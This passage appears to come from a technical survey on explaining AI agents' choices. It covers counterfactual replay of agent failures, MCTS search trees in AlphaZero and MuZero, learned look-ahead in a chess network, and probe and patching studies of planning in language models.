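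Zheng and colleagues trained linear probes on the activations of judge models as they read the traces. On the shorter Who&When runs, a probe on Qwen 2.5 7B found the faulty step 47.6 per cent of the time, while the model's own answers were right at most 14.3 per cent of the time. They conclude that the judges' activations contain information about errors that their answers don't reflect. But the probe was trained on labelled examples and the model wasn't, so the probe may have picked up regularities in the labels. In Xu and Gao's tests on a different benchmark, a probe found 77.8 per cent of injected errors but only 30.9 per cent of natural ones.

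### Running the agent again from a changed step

In *Verifying the Verifiers*, a judge that could execute code and run tests came close to human agreement on why software agents had failed, although these tools didn't help every model. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that a label based on a finished transcript can't distinguish a cause of failure from something that merely happened alongside it. They say researchers should change the supposed cause and run the agent again.

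Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, built a benchmark on this idea. Small language models work in the simulated back office of an online shop, where they issue refunds, answer customers and correct the stock. Another model reads a failed run and proposes one replacement action a′ at one step t. The software restores the exact situation before t, carries out a′, and lets the original agent continue five times. It also does this with the agent's original action aₜ, as a placebo. The score is

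(1/5) Σⱼ Yⱼ(t, a′) − (1/5) Σⱼ Yⱼ(t, aₜ),

where Yⱼ is 1 if the j-th continuation succeeds and 0 if it fails.

The placebo matters because agents often recover by luck. When the researchers replayed the agent's own action at a random step, the agent succeeded 27.7 per cent of the time. *Repair or Resample* (2026) found that asking agents to reflect on a failed answer, or giving them generic criticism, worked no better than letting them start again without guidance.

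In one run, an agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries and failed because its email was inadequate. Nine of the 13 models that Canale and Soulis tested replaced the email at step 43, and the agent then succeeded in four or five of five attempts, compared with one with the placebo. Two models made the agent look up an order at step 34, which raised its successes from none to three. Gemini 3.8 Flash changed the amount of a refund at step 42, and the agent failed every time. With the original refund, the agent had succeeded in three of five attempts, because it wrote a new email each time and often got it right. The bad email was partly bad luck, which nobody could have learned from the original transcript.

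Across 62 failures, the best model, Grok 4.7, raised the agent's success rate by 51.3 percentage points. None of the differences between the 13 models was statistically reliable, and five of the failures could not be repaired by any of them. Canale and Soulis add that a repair needn't identify the original cause. If an agent skips the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40, correcting either step may make the run succeed.

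Replay also depends on restoring everything that affects what happens next. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 situations in a test environment whose tools sometimes failed at random. Five copies of each saved situation behaved identically, but this did not show that the replay was accurate. The copies differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 situations when tools failed 5 per cent of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20 per cent of the time. The snapshots had left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers, and all 24 situations matched once this was saved too. A live website or a customer's mood is much harder to restore.

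### Alternatives and their consequences

The van's trace shows that the agent took the bridge after learning about the closure. It doesn't show which other routes the agent considered or how long they would have taken, unless the software logged this. Krarup and colleagues compute hypothetical plans, which show an alternative and its consequences. Chaduvula and colleagues note that explaining why an agent took an action requires knowing which actions were available to it at the time.

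Rerunning the agent from a changed step fills part of this gap. In an example from *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026), a software agent reads a test file at turn 3, finds the number it needs and fixes a bug. In a second run from the same point, it reads the documentation instead and never finds the number. The paper warns that one pair of random continuations can't establish what the choice contributed, so these two runs alone don't answer "why the test file rather than the documentation?" Even hundreds of continuations would show only how this agent copes after reading the documentation. A planner would look for the best way to continue from there, which may be much better than what the agent does.

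The comparison also doesn't explain why the agent opened the test file. To investigate that, researchers have to change what the agent has seen, not what it does. They could delete the closure report from the van agent's history and see whether the agent still takes the bridge. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment in which researchers took a false claim from a model's own reasoning and presented it, word for word, as coming from a user or a tool. The model then explicitly corrected the claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often. But such edits have to fit the state of the world. If an agent has already refunded a customer and researchers delete the refund from its history, they are testing it in a situation that might never arise in a real run.

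## Does a search tree explain a choice that learned estimates guided?

A game program that uses Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) keeps the record of alternatives that the van agent's trace lacked. After choosing a move, it still has a tree of the continuations it tried, with figures for how often it tried each one and how well each turned out. But the tree does not fully explain the move, because a neural network determined which continuations went into it and supplied most of the figures.

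The standard example is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how the program combines the exact rules of each game with a network that takes a position and returns a prior for every move and a value estimate for the position. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, while Stockfish, the conventional program it beat in a 100-game match, examined 70 million. AlphaZero can win with so few because its network steers the search away from almost all possible lines of play.

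### One simulation

The search consists of many simulations, each of which adds one position to the tree. A simulation has four steps:

1. Selection: starting from the current position, the program follows moves that are already in the tree. At each position it takes the move with the highest score, until it makes a move that leads out of the tree.
2. Expansion: it adds the position it has reached. The rules of the game determine what that position is and which moves are legal there.
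3. Evaluation: the network gives the new position a value estimate v and gives each legal move a prior. If the game is over, the program uses the real result instead. (Older versions of MCTS have no network and play random moves to the end of the game.)
4. Backup: the program goes back along the path. Every move on it gets one more visit, and its average value Q changes to (n × Q + v) / (n + 1), where n is its number of visits before this simulation. In a two-player game, v counts from the point of view of whoever made the move.

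The score in the selection step is

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n),

where P is the move's prior, N the number of visits to the position, n the number of visits to the move, and c a constant. Q favours moves that have done well so far. The other term favours moves that the network rates highly and that the search has seldom tried, and it shrinks as the visits to a move build up. In the version that Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) describe in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, values in board games run from 0 to 1 and a move that has no visits yet has a Q of 0. The search therefore treats an untried move as a certain loss until the second term makes up for it.

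In training, AlphaZero ran 800 simulations for each move. In matches, it played the move its search had visited most, which was not always the one with the highest average value.

### A move the search never tries

Suppose a position has two legal moves. Move A has a prior of 0.95, and every simulation that tries it returns a value of 0.50. Move B has a prior of 0.05. Let c be 1. Both moves score 0 before the first simulation, so suppose the search breaks the tie by trying A first.

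| Simulations so far, all of A | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.975 | 0.050 |
| 25 | 0.683 | 0.250 |
| 100 | 0.594 | 0.500 |
| 135 | 0.5812 | 0.5809 |
| 136 | 0.5809 | 0.5831 |

The search first tries B after 136 simulations of A. If the program stops at 100, the tree contains nothing below B. A user who asks "Why not B?" will probably expect to hear that B is worse. The true answer is that the search did not examine B, so the program has no evidence that B is worse.

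The search never tried B mainly because of the network's prior. If the network had given B a prior of 0.06 instead of 0.05 (and A 0.94), the search would have tried B on its hundredth and last simulation. Nothing in the tree explains why the network gave B 0.05. Explaining that requires the methods for looking inside networks, with all their difficulties.

The search settings matter too. With the value of c that Schrittwieser and colleagues use, about 1.25 for a search of this size, the search first tries B after 98 simulations. If untried moves counted as 0.50 instead of 0, it would try B after 19. But anyone can read these settings in the program and work out their effect, which is not true of the network's weights.

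### Making the search examine B

Software can answer the user's question by running a second search that has to begin with B. This is the same idea as Krarup and colleagues' hypothetical plan.

Suppose B's average turns out to be 0.30. The user learns that A looks better, by 0.50 to 0.30. This comparison justifies the program's choice, but it isn't why the program chose A, because the program did not have B's average when it moved.

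Now suppose B's average is 0.80. A was then a mistake by the program's own standards, and a longer search would have corrected it. From the 137th simulation onwards, every simulation goes to B. B overtakes A in visits at the 273rd, and a search of 800 simulations gives A 136 visits and B 664, so the program plays B. After 200 simulations, however, the program still plays A, because A has 136 visits and B only 64, even though B's average is 0.80 and A's is 0.50. An explanation that mentioned only the averages would make that choice look irrational.

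A forced search therefore allows a comparison between the chosen move and one the program didn't examine, and it can show whether the program would have chosen differently with more time. But it can't make the figure for B as reliable as the figure for A. Both are averages of the network's value estimates, and the network was trained on few positions that follow moves it rarely plays.

Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that this can be a serious problem. They replaced the search in MuZero, AlphaZero's successor, with a breadth-first search, which tries every move regardless of its prior. Performance fell sharply, even when they gave the program an exact simulator. In Sokoban there are five possible actions, so a search with five simulations tries each action once and picks the one with the highest value.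 This did much worse than following the prior without any search. Hamrick and colleagues suggest that value estimates are more often badly wrong for actions with a low prior. The forced search of B should therefore go deep enough for later positions to correct the first estimate.

### Searches that could have happened

*Explainable Search*, by Baier and Kaisers, anticipated the problem of moves that the search didn't examine. In their example, a chess student asks a tutoring program why its suggestion is so timid when the student could capture the opponent's queen. The capture leads to such an obviously bad exchange that the search skipped it, so the best explanation for the suggestion is in a part of the game that the search didn't explore. Baier and Kaisers propose that the program construct an alternative search, for instance one that favors capturing the queen, and contrast it with the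 original.

Baier and Kaisers also allow that the student may be right. A longer search may show that the capture leads to a strong position, and the program should then change its suggestion. This approach is more modest than model reconciliation, which corrects only the user. It also suits MCTS better, because a search with a time limit can't guarantee that it has found the best move. They also warn about hindsight, since ignoring the capture may have been reasonable in the time available even if it was the better move.

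Their paper is a research agenda and reports no experiments. Another of its challenges is to explain the search and the network together by pointing out surprises, which are moves that the network rated low and the search found to be best, or the reverse. The program would have to explain both the network's initial rating and what is special about the position.

### Statistics and proofs

Most systems built so far leave the network out. An, Baier and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling MCTS explainability*, translate the user's requirements into formal logic, check them against the states and actions that the search visited, and use templates to turn the results into text. In a survey of 82 people, participants clearly preferred these explanations to the alternatives. Preference is evidence of plausibility, in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense, but the logical check also gives some assurance of accuracy,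 at least about the part of the tree that the search built.

Kowalski, Winands and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Explaining Monte-Carlo Tree Search by Using Its Enhancements*, take advantage of the extra information that improved versions of MCTS collect. Their program works in Ludii, a system with over 1,400 games, and needs no knowledge of any particular game. Three of the enhancements are especially useful for explanation:

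- Score bounds record the best and worst results still possible after a move. When the two meet, the result is certain.
- Move averages record how well a move has done in all simulations, whatever the position.
- Reply averages do the same for pairs of moves, and so show how well a move works as an answer to the one before it.

Score bounds give the best explanations. In one position in Breakthrough, a game about getting a piece across the board, the chosen move had an average score equivalent to a 73 per cent chance of winning. But the search had also found a forced win, so the program could report that the move "leads to a proven win in 2 turns". Unlike the average, this statement depends only on the rules, so it would still be true if every estimate in the tree were wrong, and anyone can check it by playing through the possible replies.

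The other averages can provide context. In a second Breakthrough position, the program picked a move with a poor general record (0.28, compared with 0.50 for the next best option). But as a reply to the opponent's last move, it averaged 0.72, while the alternative averaged 0.48. A learner could see from this that the move is usually weak but is a good answer to what the opponent has just done.

An example from Gomoku, where players try to get five stones in a row, shows how search statistics can mislead. The program ran 4,671 simulations and chose a move with 1,111 visits and an estimated 54.91 per cent chance of winning. According to the generated text, the position is balanced, yet 89 of the 221 available moves have a "decisive advantage". One of them is listed as 45.09 percentage points better than the chosen move, which implies a 100 per cent chance of winning. Most likely, the search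 had tried that move only a few times and happened to win each time. The text attributes its rejection to a slightly worse score on another heuristic. That score may well have influenced the search, but a reader would still think the program had passed up a sure win. Any explanation that quotes an average from a search tree should also give the number of visits.

Kowalski and colleagues present their system as a proof of concept and did not test it on users.

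### A language model that reads the tree

Explanations based on logic and templates take work to set up for each new task. *Combining LLMs with Logic-Based Framework to Explain MCTS* (2025) uses a language model to turn free-form questions into logical statements, but keeps the logic. Lu, Bahavarnia and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search*, remove it. Their system has five parts:

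1. It saves the tree at every decision, with visits, average values, available actions and outcomes.
2. A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, works out what type of question the user is asking and which state, action or path it concerns.
3. A detector checks whether the tree holds enough evidence to answer.
4. If it doesn't, the system runs more simulations from the node in question.
5. The language model writes an answer from the statistics.

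Our question "Why not B?" requires the third and fourth parts. The detector would detect that B has no visits, and the system would examine B before answering.

Lu and colleagues tested the system on FrozenLake, a small icy grid where an agent must reach a goal without falling into holes and sometimes slides in the wrong direction. They wrote 21 questions, each paired with a saved tree. The language model correctly identified the type of question in 18 cases, the state in 20, the path in 19 and the action in only 15. The action errors are worrying because a system that mistakes the action will explain the wrong foil. The detector was right all 21 times, but it follows hand-written rules with a person involved. Lu and colleagues did not evaluate the extra simulations separately.

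They also checked whether the answers mentioned the key evidence, and 15 of the 21 passed every check, though the paper's text and results table are inconsistent on some of the individual checks. But an answer can mention the right evidence and get it wrong, as the paper's example shows. The user asks why the agent went left. The answer correctly reports that going left had the highest average value, −0.733 over 363 visits, compared with −0.789 for down and −0.761 for right. It then gives risk as the reason the agent rejected the other two, but puts the risk of going down at 34.1 per cent and, a few lines later, at 78.4 per cent. Going left had a risk of 58.4 per cent, so if the first figure were right, down would have been the safest of the three. The answer also omits the remaining action, and Lu and colleagues note that the user can't tell whether it was unavailable, unexplored or forgotten.

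Running more simulations after the agent has chosen also makes it harder to explain the choice faithfully, because the new evidence did not exist at the time. The explanation should keep that evidence separate from what the agent had when it chose. For example, it would be accurate to say "The search had not examined B; a later search gives it 0.30", but false to say "The agent rejected B because its value was 0.30". A language model that receives both searches merged into one tree lacks the information to tell which statement is true.

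### When the simulator is learned too

Every position in AlphaZero's chess search tree is a real one because the program has the rules, so a user who doubts an explanation can set up the board and play through the moves. Schrittwieser and colleagues built MuZero to work without the rules, and its tree does not contain board positions that a user can check this way. MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi, slightly surpassed it at Go, and set a record on 57 Atari games.

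MuZero's network has three parts. A representation function h turns what the program observes into a latent state, which is a list of numbers. A dynamics function g takes a latent state and an action and returns the next latent state and a reward. A prediction function f takes a latent state and returns a prior and a value estimate:

s⁰ = h(observations)

rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ)

pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ)

The search is much the same as before, except that it now uses g in place of the rules. MuZero is given the legal moves in the current position, but deeper in the tree the search can consider illegal moves or continue after the game has ended.

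In training, the program compares the rewards, values and priors it predicted for the next five steps with what happened in real games and in earlier searches. It never compares a latent state with the position that state is supposed to represent. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that such a model can predict values correctly while getting observations wrong. If the van's agent had learned its simulator this way, the tree might include a future in which the van unloads a parcel it never loaded, yet still give a sensible estimate of the arrival time.

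*Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) shows that, under a mild assumption, reducing a version of MuZero's training error also makes the model's values more accurate for the program's own way of playing. This result guarantees little about moves the program rarely makes, which are the ones users tend to ask about.

### What the latent states contain

Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) studied what MuZero's states represent in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*. They trained five versions of the program to play 9 × 9 Go, Gomoku, and the Atari games Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong. Each version had a decoder, an extra network that turns latent states back into boards or screens. Training the decoder alongside the rest changes the program slightly, but its strength stayed roughly the same in most of the games.

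In the two board games, the decoded boards were accurate for the first few imagined moves and blurred after about 20. The decoded Atari screens were worse. In Breakout the decoder couldn't show the ball even for the current screen, and in Ms. Pacman the moving objects were unclear. This doesn't show that MuZero ignores the ball. Like a probe, a decoder may fail to extract information that the rest of the network uses, and a tiny ball contributes very little to the difference between two images.

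In the decoded tree from a Gomoku game, positions that could occur in play came out clearly. The tree also contained a stone placed on an occupied point and a line in which White completes five in a row after Black has already won, and the decoder produced blurred boards for both. White's impossible win barely affected the value estimate, which continued to favour Black. In general, values stayed accurate for about ten moves past the end of a game. Impossible states became more common near the end of a game and in larger searches.

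Guei and colleagues also examined why a program with such a faulty simulator plays so well. In Go, the error in a single value estimate grew with the number of imagined moves. But the search uses averages, and the error in an average over 15 or 30 successive states was much smaller, probably because overestimates and underestimates cancel out. In Pong, averaging made no difference, which suggests the errors there mostly go in the same direction. More simulations improved play in Go and Gomoku, but in Breakout and Ms. Pacman performance fell once the search reached thousands of simulations.

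MuZero's search can play well even if many of its individual lines are wrong, as long as the errors cancel out. This makes its choices harder to explain, because people generally want to hear a line of play, such as "if I do this, the opponent does that, and then I lose a piece." An explanation that picks one line from the tree loses the benefit of averaging, and the line may include illegal moves.

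### Forcing a search in a learned model

Making the search examine B is also riskier here. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) compared the rewards that MuZero's learned model predicted for a sequence of actions with the rewards the agent would actually have received. The study trained 30 agents on each of two simple control tasks, Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, and 20 on Breakout. The predictions were almost perfect for very short sequences but got steadily worse for longer ones, even for actions the agent would normally take.

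They then ranked every possible sequence of four actions (eight in Cart Pole) by how likely the agent was to choose it. The model's error was larger for less likely sequences, so if a user asks about a move with a low prior, the answer will rely on the model's least accurate predictions.

In another experiment, He and colleagues gave every action the same prior and replaced the value estimates with random play inside the model. This search worked to some extent in Cart Pole but failed completely in the other two tasks. With the usual prior, the search stayed closer to futures that the model predicts well. The prior in MuZero thus saves time and also keeps the search away from the model's mistakes. "The search ignored B because the network gave it a low prior" is still true, but we can no longer assume that examining B would have helped. The software should run the forced search in a real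 simulator if possible, and otherwise warn the user that the figure for B is unreliable.

### How much the search contributes

A search tree can explain a choice only to the extent that the search affected that choice. Hamrick and colleagues measured this effect on eight tasks, including 9 × 9 Go, Sokoban, and several video games and control problems. They trained versions of MuZero that used the full search for some purposes and not for others, and scored them on a scale where an untrained network gets 0 and the full program gets 100.

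| What the program uses the full search for | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nothing (it looks one step ahead to produce training targets) | 46.7 |
| Training targets for the prior | 68.5 |
| Choosing actions during training | 66.7 |
| Both of these | 90.3 |
| Both of these, and choosing actions after training | 100 |

Most of the benefit of search comes during training. In a separate comparison that excluded Go, searching after training added an average of 7.4 percentage points. Of the eight tasks, only Go and Acrobot, a control problem of swinging up a jointed arm, benefited strongly. Schrittwieser et al. found that MuZero played Atari games well with a single simulation, which amounts to following the prior, and that extra search stopped helping at around 100 simulations. In Go, MuZero kept improving with far longer searches than it had used in training. He et al. did find a substantial benefit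 from search in all three of their tasks, so the effect varies with the set-up.

Similar scores don't prove that the program would have made the same moves without the search. For a single move, we can easily check this by comparing the move the program played with the one that had the highest prior. If they differ, the search changed the decision, and the tree contains whatever changed it, such as a reply that refutes the network's first choice. Baier and Kaisers would like programs to point out these surprises.

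If the search chooses the move the prior already favored, the tree explains much less. In our example, the search chose that move only because the prior kept it from trying anything else, so the match is not independent support for the network. The tree strongly supports the move only if the search visited the alternatives a fair number of times and they did worse.

The prior has a history of its own. During training, the network learns to predict how earlier searches divided their visits among the moves. B's 0.05 may therefore reflect thousands of searches in similar positions, which looked at moves like B and found little in them. In that case a search does lie behind the neglect of B, but the program hasn't kept its tree, and all that remains is its effect on the weights. (Whether a trained network also looks ahead internally when it computes a prior is a separate question.)

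### What the tree leaves to the network

"Why this move?" covers several smaller questions, and they have different answers in the two programs.

| Question | AlphaZero | MuZero |
|---|---|---|
| How thoroughly did the search examine each move? | The tree records this | The tree records this |
| Why did it examine A more than B? | Average values from the tree, priors from the network | The same |
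| Could this line of play really happen? | Yes, by the rules of the game | Uncertain after the first move |
| Why is the position at the end of the line good? | Only the network can account for this, unless the game is over there | Only the network can account for this |
| Is the move certain to win? | A tree with exact rules can prove it | The tree cannot prove it |

In the 100-simulation example, a faithful answer to "Why A rather than B?" would be: "The search spent all 100 simulations on A and none on B, because the network gave B a prior of 0.05. A later search gives B an average of 0.80, so A was probably a mistake." The tree and the selection rule supply all of this answer except why the prior was 0.05 and what the 0.80 is based on. In MuZero, the later search would also depend on a model that is probably least accurate after B, so the answer should say only that B should be examined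 further, not that A was probably a mistake.

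## Do networks plan internally, and does that planning decide what they do?

The search tree could not explain why the network gave move B a prior of 0.05. The network may look ahead while computing the prior and work out that B loses a piece two moves later, or it may only have learned that moves resembling B tend to be bad. If it looks ahead, questions such as "what was it aiming at?" and "what did it reject?" have true answers inside the network. If it only recognises types of move, "it avoided B because B would lose a piece" may be sound chess advice, but it does not describe how the network produced the prior.

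The Sokoban network shows that a small network can form a plan and act on it. Researchers have since looked for this kind of planning in a strong chess network and in language models, where it is much harder to establish.

### Future moves in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is a chess engine that works like AlphaZero. Its policy network, the part that computes the priors, keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can examine what it stores on a particular square. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied this network with the search switched off.

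They started with 900,000 puzzles, each with one winning first move and a known best line of play. They discarded the puzzles that a smaller, weaker version of Leela could solve, because simple rules of thumb might be enough for those, and also the ones that Leela got wrong. About 22,500 remained. In one of them, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. (The researchers count each player's turn as a move, so the rook makes the third move.)

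If the network looks ahead here, it should need information about h4 to choose the knight move. The researchers tested this with activation patching. They made small changes to each board, such as removing a piece, and kept the changes that strongly affected Leela's choice but barely affected the weaker network's. Then they copied the activations for one square from the altered board into the run on the original board. They measured the effect on the log odds of the correct first move, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability the network gives that move.

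Patching the square where the third move ends, at layer 10 of 15, lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, which would take a move's probability from 50 to 13 per cent. Patching the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the first move's destination, lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, which would take the probability from 50 to 37 per cent.

The researchers also examined the network's attention heads, which carry information between squares. One head often carries information from the third move's destination back to the first move's. Deleting this single connection lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10 per cent of puzzles. Other heads follow the moves of a particular piece, such as a rook. In puzzles with longer lines, the researchers took the heads for the piece that makes the third move and blocked them from carrying information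 out of that move's destination, which hides what the piece could do from there. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of these puzzles, while blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

A probe that received the first move's destination identified the third move's destination with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights.

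These results apply to difficult puzzles that Leela solves. In 83 per cent of them, the opponent's reply lands on the square the player has just moved to, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the other puzzles. Jenner and colleagues followed only the best line, so they didn't test whether the network compares it with other lines.

### Longer lines and rival moves

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the experiments to the fifth and seventh moves. Probes identified the seventh move's destination better than on a random network, but their accuracy was low. The head that carries information back from the third move also does so from the fifth in some puzzles. How much this head matters depends heavily on the type of position. It matters most when the opponent captures the piece that has just moved, and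 when the line ends in checkmate.

Cruz also selected 609 puzzles in which Leela gave two good first moves, A and B, a probability of about one half each. Damaging the information about the third move in B's line often made the network more likely to play A, and vice versa. This is evidence that the network represents both continuations. It is weaker evidence that the network compares them, because the probabilities must add up to 1, so anything that makes B less likely will tend to make A more likely.

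The probes also detected the opponent's replies, but patching the squares of those replies had no clear effect unless one of the player's own moves used the same square. Cruz accepts that the experiments can't show whether the network is planning or matching sophisticated patterns.

### Solutions that the network finds and drops

Even if Leela does look ahead, its look-ahead might not determine its move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) tested what the network would play if it stopped early, by switching off everything after a given layer and passing the activations straight to the part that turns them into move probabilities. In some puzzles, activations from an earlier layer produced the winning move but the final output did not. Using much the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles", compared with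 23,601 that the network solved.

Look-ahead seems to work normally in the forgotten puzzles. Patching gave the same pattern as before, with somewhat smaller effects, and probes identified the third move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent in solved puzzles. In one puzzle with a checkmate in two, the network gave the winning move a final probability of 5.8 per cent. Deleting the connection that carries information back from the third move reduced this to 1.0 per cent. The look-ahead therefore supported the right move, but something else outweighed it.

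The network appears to forget these solutions because it has learned to prefer safe play. The winning line involves a sacrifice in 87.3 per cent of forgotten puzzles, and in 68.3 per cent the network plays a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues scored the moves that each layer preferred for their effect on threats and on the safety of both kings. Earlier layers favoured attack, while later ones shifted towards defence. The researchers then tried steering the network by adding a vector to its activations at layer 13 that reduced the weight on the opponent's threats. With this change, the network solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles.

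This figure doesn't show that the steering merely uncovered solutions the network had already found. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same steering recovered 62.4 per cent of the forgotten ones but also 34.4 per cent of those that no layer had solved. The steering makes the network play more aggressively, which helps in puzzles whose answers are mostly sacrifices. It also made the network fail 129 puzzles it had previously solved. But it recovered forgotten puzzles at nearly twice the rate of the others, and random vectors helped far less. More direct evidence of an override is that in 63.4 per cent of forgotten puzzles, the network still ranked the right move first after its last attention step and dropped it only in the calculation that followed.

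The network probably plays safe in these positions because safe play is usually right in ordinary games, and the preference carries over to positions where it is wrong. If these positions had come up in training, the network would have learned to play the sacrifice. When the researchers ran the search that generates Leela's training targets, it put 93.1 per cent of its visits on the winning move.

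This also matters for explanations based on the search tree. "The search neglected B because its prior was 0.05" could be true even if the network's own look-ahead favoured B.

### Rhymes chosen in advance

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so it could leave the choice of a rhyme until the end of the line. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku chooses the rhyme earlier. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the line became "His hunger was a powerful habit", with changes to the words before the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself.

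Jacopin (2026) reports in *Planning or Improvisation?* that when the study's researchers injected a planned word in a test on 25 poems, the model ended its line with that word 70 per cent of the time. When they varied the position of the intervention in the carrot poem, it worked only at the line break. But they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

Smaller models seem to work without a plan. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave the same line to Gemma-2-2B, which has about two billion weights. The model wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", but the features that promote "habit" affected the output only at the last word. The researchers call this improvisation.

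Nainani and colleagues did find signs of planning when the same model wrote code. In one task, it had to sort a list by the second item in each entry. Suppressing a feature for the "1" that specifies the second item made the model close the bracket early and leave out the instruction. Another example is less convincing. They trace a plan for the "2" in a formula for tetrahedral numbers back to the word "find", apparently in the instruction to find the n-th tetrahedral number. A language model's activations depend only on the text so far, so its activations at "find" could not have depended on which formula it would need.

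Jacopin tested four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion weights. Injecting features for a new rhyme affected the rhyme only at the end of the prompt, just before the rhyming word. The choice of features could explain this, because Jacopin had selected them for directly promoting particular words. When Jacopin injected one at the line break, the model usually wrote the promoted word immediately and then rhymed as before. A further experiment avoids this problem by using no features. It replaced all the activations at the line break with those from a nearly identical poem that called for a different rhyme. The model switched to the other rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement.

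### Information that the model doesn't use

Larger models have information about the upcoming rhyme at the line break. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, trained probes on 14 models from three families to predict the rhyming word, which came about eight tokens later. The advantage of probing at the line break rather than at the next token increased with model size.

They then patched in activations from a poem with a different rhyme, either at the line break or at the last word of the first line. The table gives the percentage of completions that switched to the other rhyme when they patched every layer at once.

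| Model | Patched at the last word | Patched at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76 | 1 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85 | 67 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75 | 2 |

Of the 14 models, only Gemma-3-27B relied on what it had stored at the line break. The others used the earlier word that the new line had to rhyme with. In Llama, replacing the supposed plan at the line break changes almost nothing, although a probe there would suggest that a plan exists.

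The result for Gemma-3-27B comes from only five pairs of poems, but the details support it. Around layer 30, patching the last word stops working and patching the line break starts to work. Ma and Rui traced most of this shift to five attention heads. Even so, the heads may carry only the sound the next line has to end with. The model could store that sound at the line break and choose a word only when it has to produce one.

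Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reach the much more generous conclusion in *What's the plan?* that implicit planning is universal in models with 1 to 32 billion weights. They steered 23 open models of this size towards new rhymes. In most of them, however, steering worked well only at the last word of the first line. Changing the activations there is rather like changing the word the model has to rhyme with, which would also affect a model that improvises.

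They have a better argument from a test they call regeneration. They removed the last word from the second line of a couplet and asked models to complete the line without seeing the first one. The models produced the original rhyme more often than chance, and they completed steered lines with the new rhyme about as often as they completed ordinary lines with the original one. So the earlier words in the line help produce the rhyme. This could be planning, but the topic could also explain it. A first line that ends in "night" is likely to be followed by a line about the night, which may well end in "light" even if the model never planned for it.

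### Does the goal shape the steps before it?

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, propose a stricter test. A probe could predict many future outputs of a model that counts 0, 2, 4, 6, but counting doesn't require a plan. They therefore require the model's representation of a future word to have two effects. It must cause the model to produce that word, which they call forward planning, and to write something beforehand that prepares for the word, which they call backward planning. A model that reads "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin", and this may be why it later writes "Austin". But it would write "is" first whatever the capital was, so this isn't backward planning.

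Their simplest case is the choice between "a" and "an". After "Someone who handles financial records is", the model should write "an", but only because "accountant" comes next. They tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. The two smallest always wrote "a", while the largest got more than 80 per cent of the "an" cases right. When it succeeded, features for the planned word were active before the article. Setting these features to zero made "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five made it more likely where a model had failed. These effects were much weaker when the researchers froze all the other features, so the "accountant" features work largely through other features that choose the article.

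In this case "it wrote 'an' because it was going to write 'accountant'" is a true causal explanation, although the plan is only two words long. The same models did much worse on couplets. Steering the rhyme features at the end of the first line made the larger models produce the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, and it changed the words in between. To test whether those words prepared for the new rhyme, the researchers removed the last word from both the steered and the original lines, then steered the model towards the new rhyme as it completed them. It produced that rhyme equally often in both cases, so the models were planning the rhyme in advance but hardly choosing the earlier words to lead up to it.

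The larger models had a few exceptions, such as features for "night" that prompted the whole phrase "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models learn to plan piecemeal, starting with common cases like "an", rather than acquiring one general mechanism. Size clearly helps within the Qwen family, but it can't be the only factor, because Gemma-3-27B uses its line break and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B doesn't. All these open models are well behind today's leading ones, which may plan more.

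### From a represented future to a planned choice

A network can represent a future move without using that information to choose its current move, so finding the representation doesn't show that the network planned. Patching the activations where a probe found the future move tests whether the network uses it. Most of Ma and Rui's models failed this test. Leela passed for the player's own future moves, but not clearly for the opponent's.

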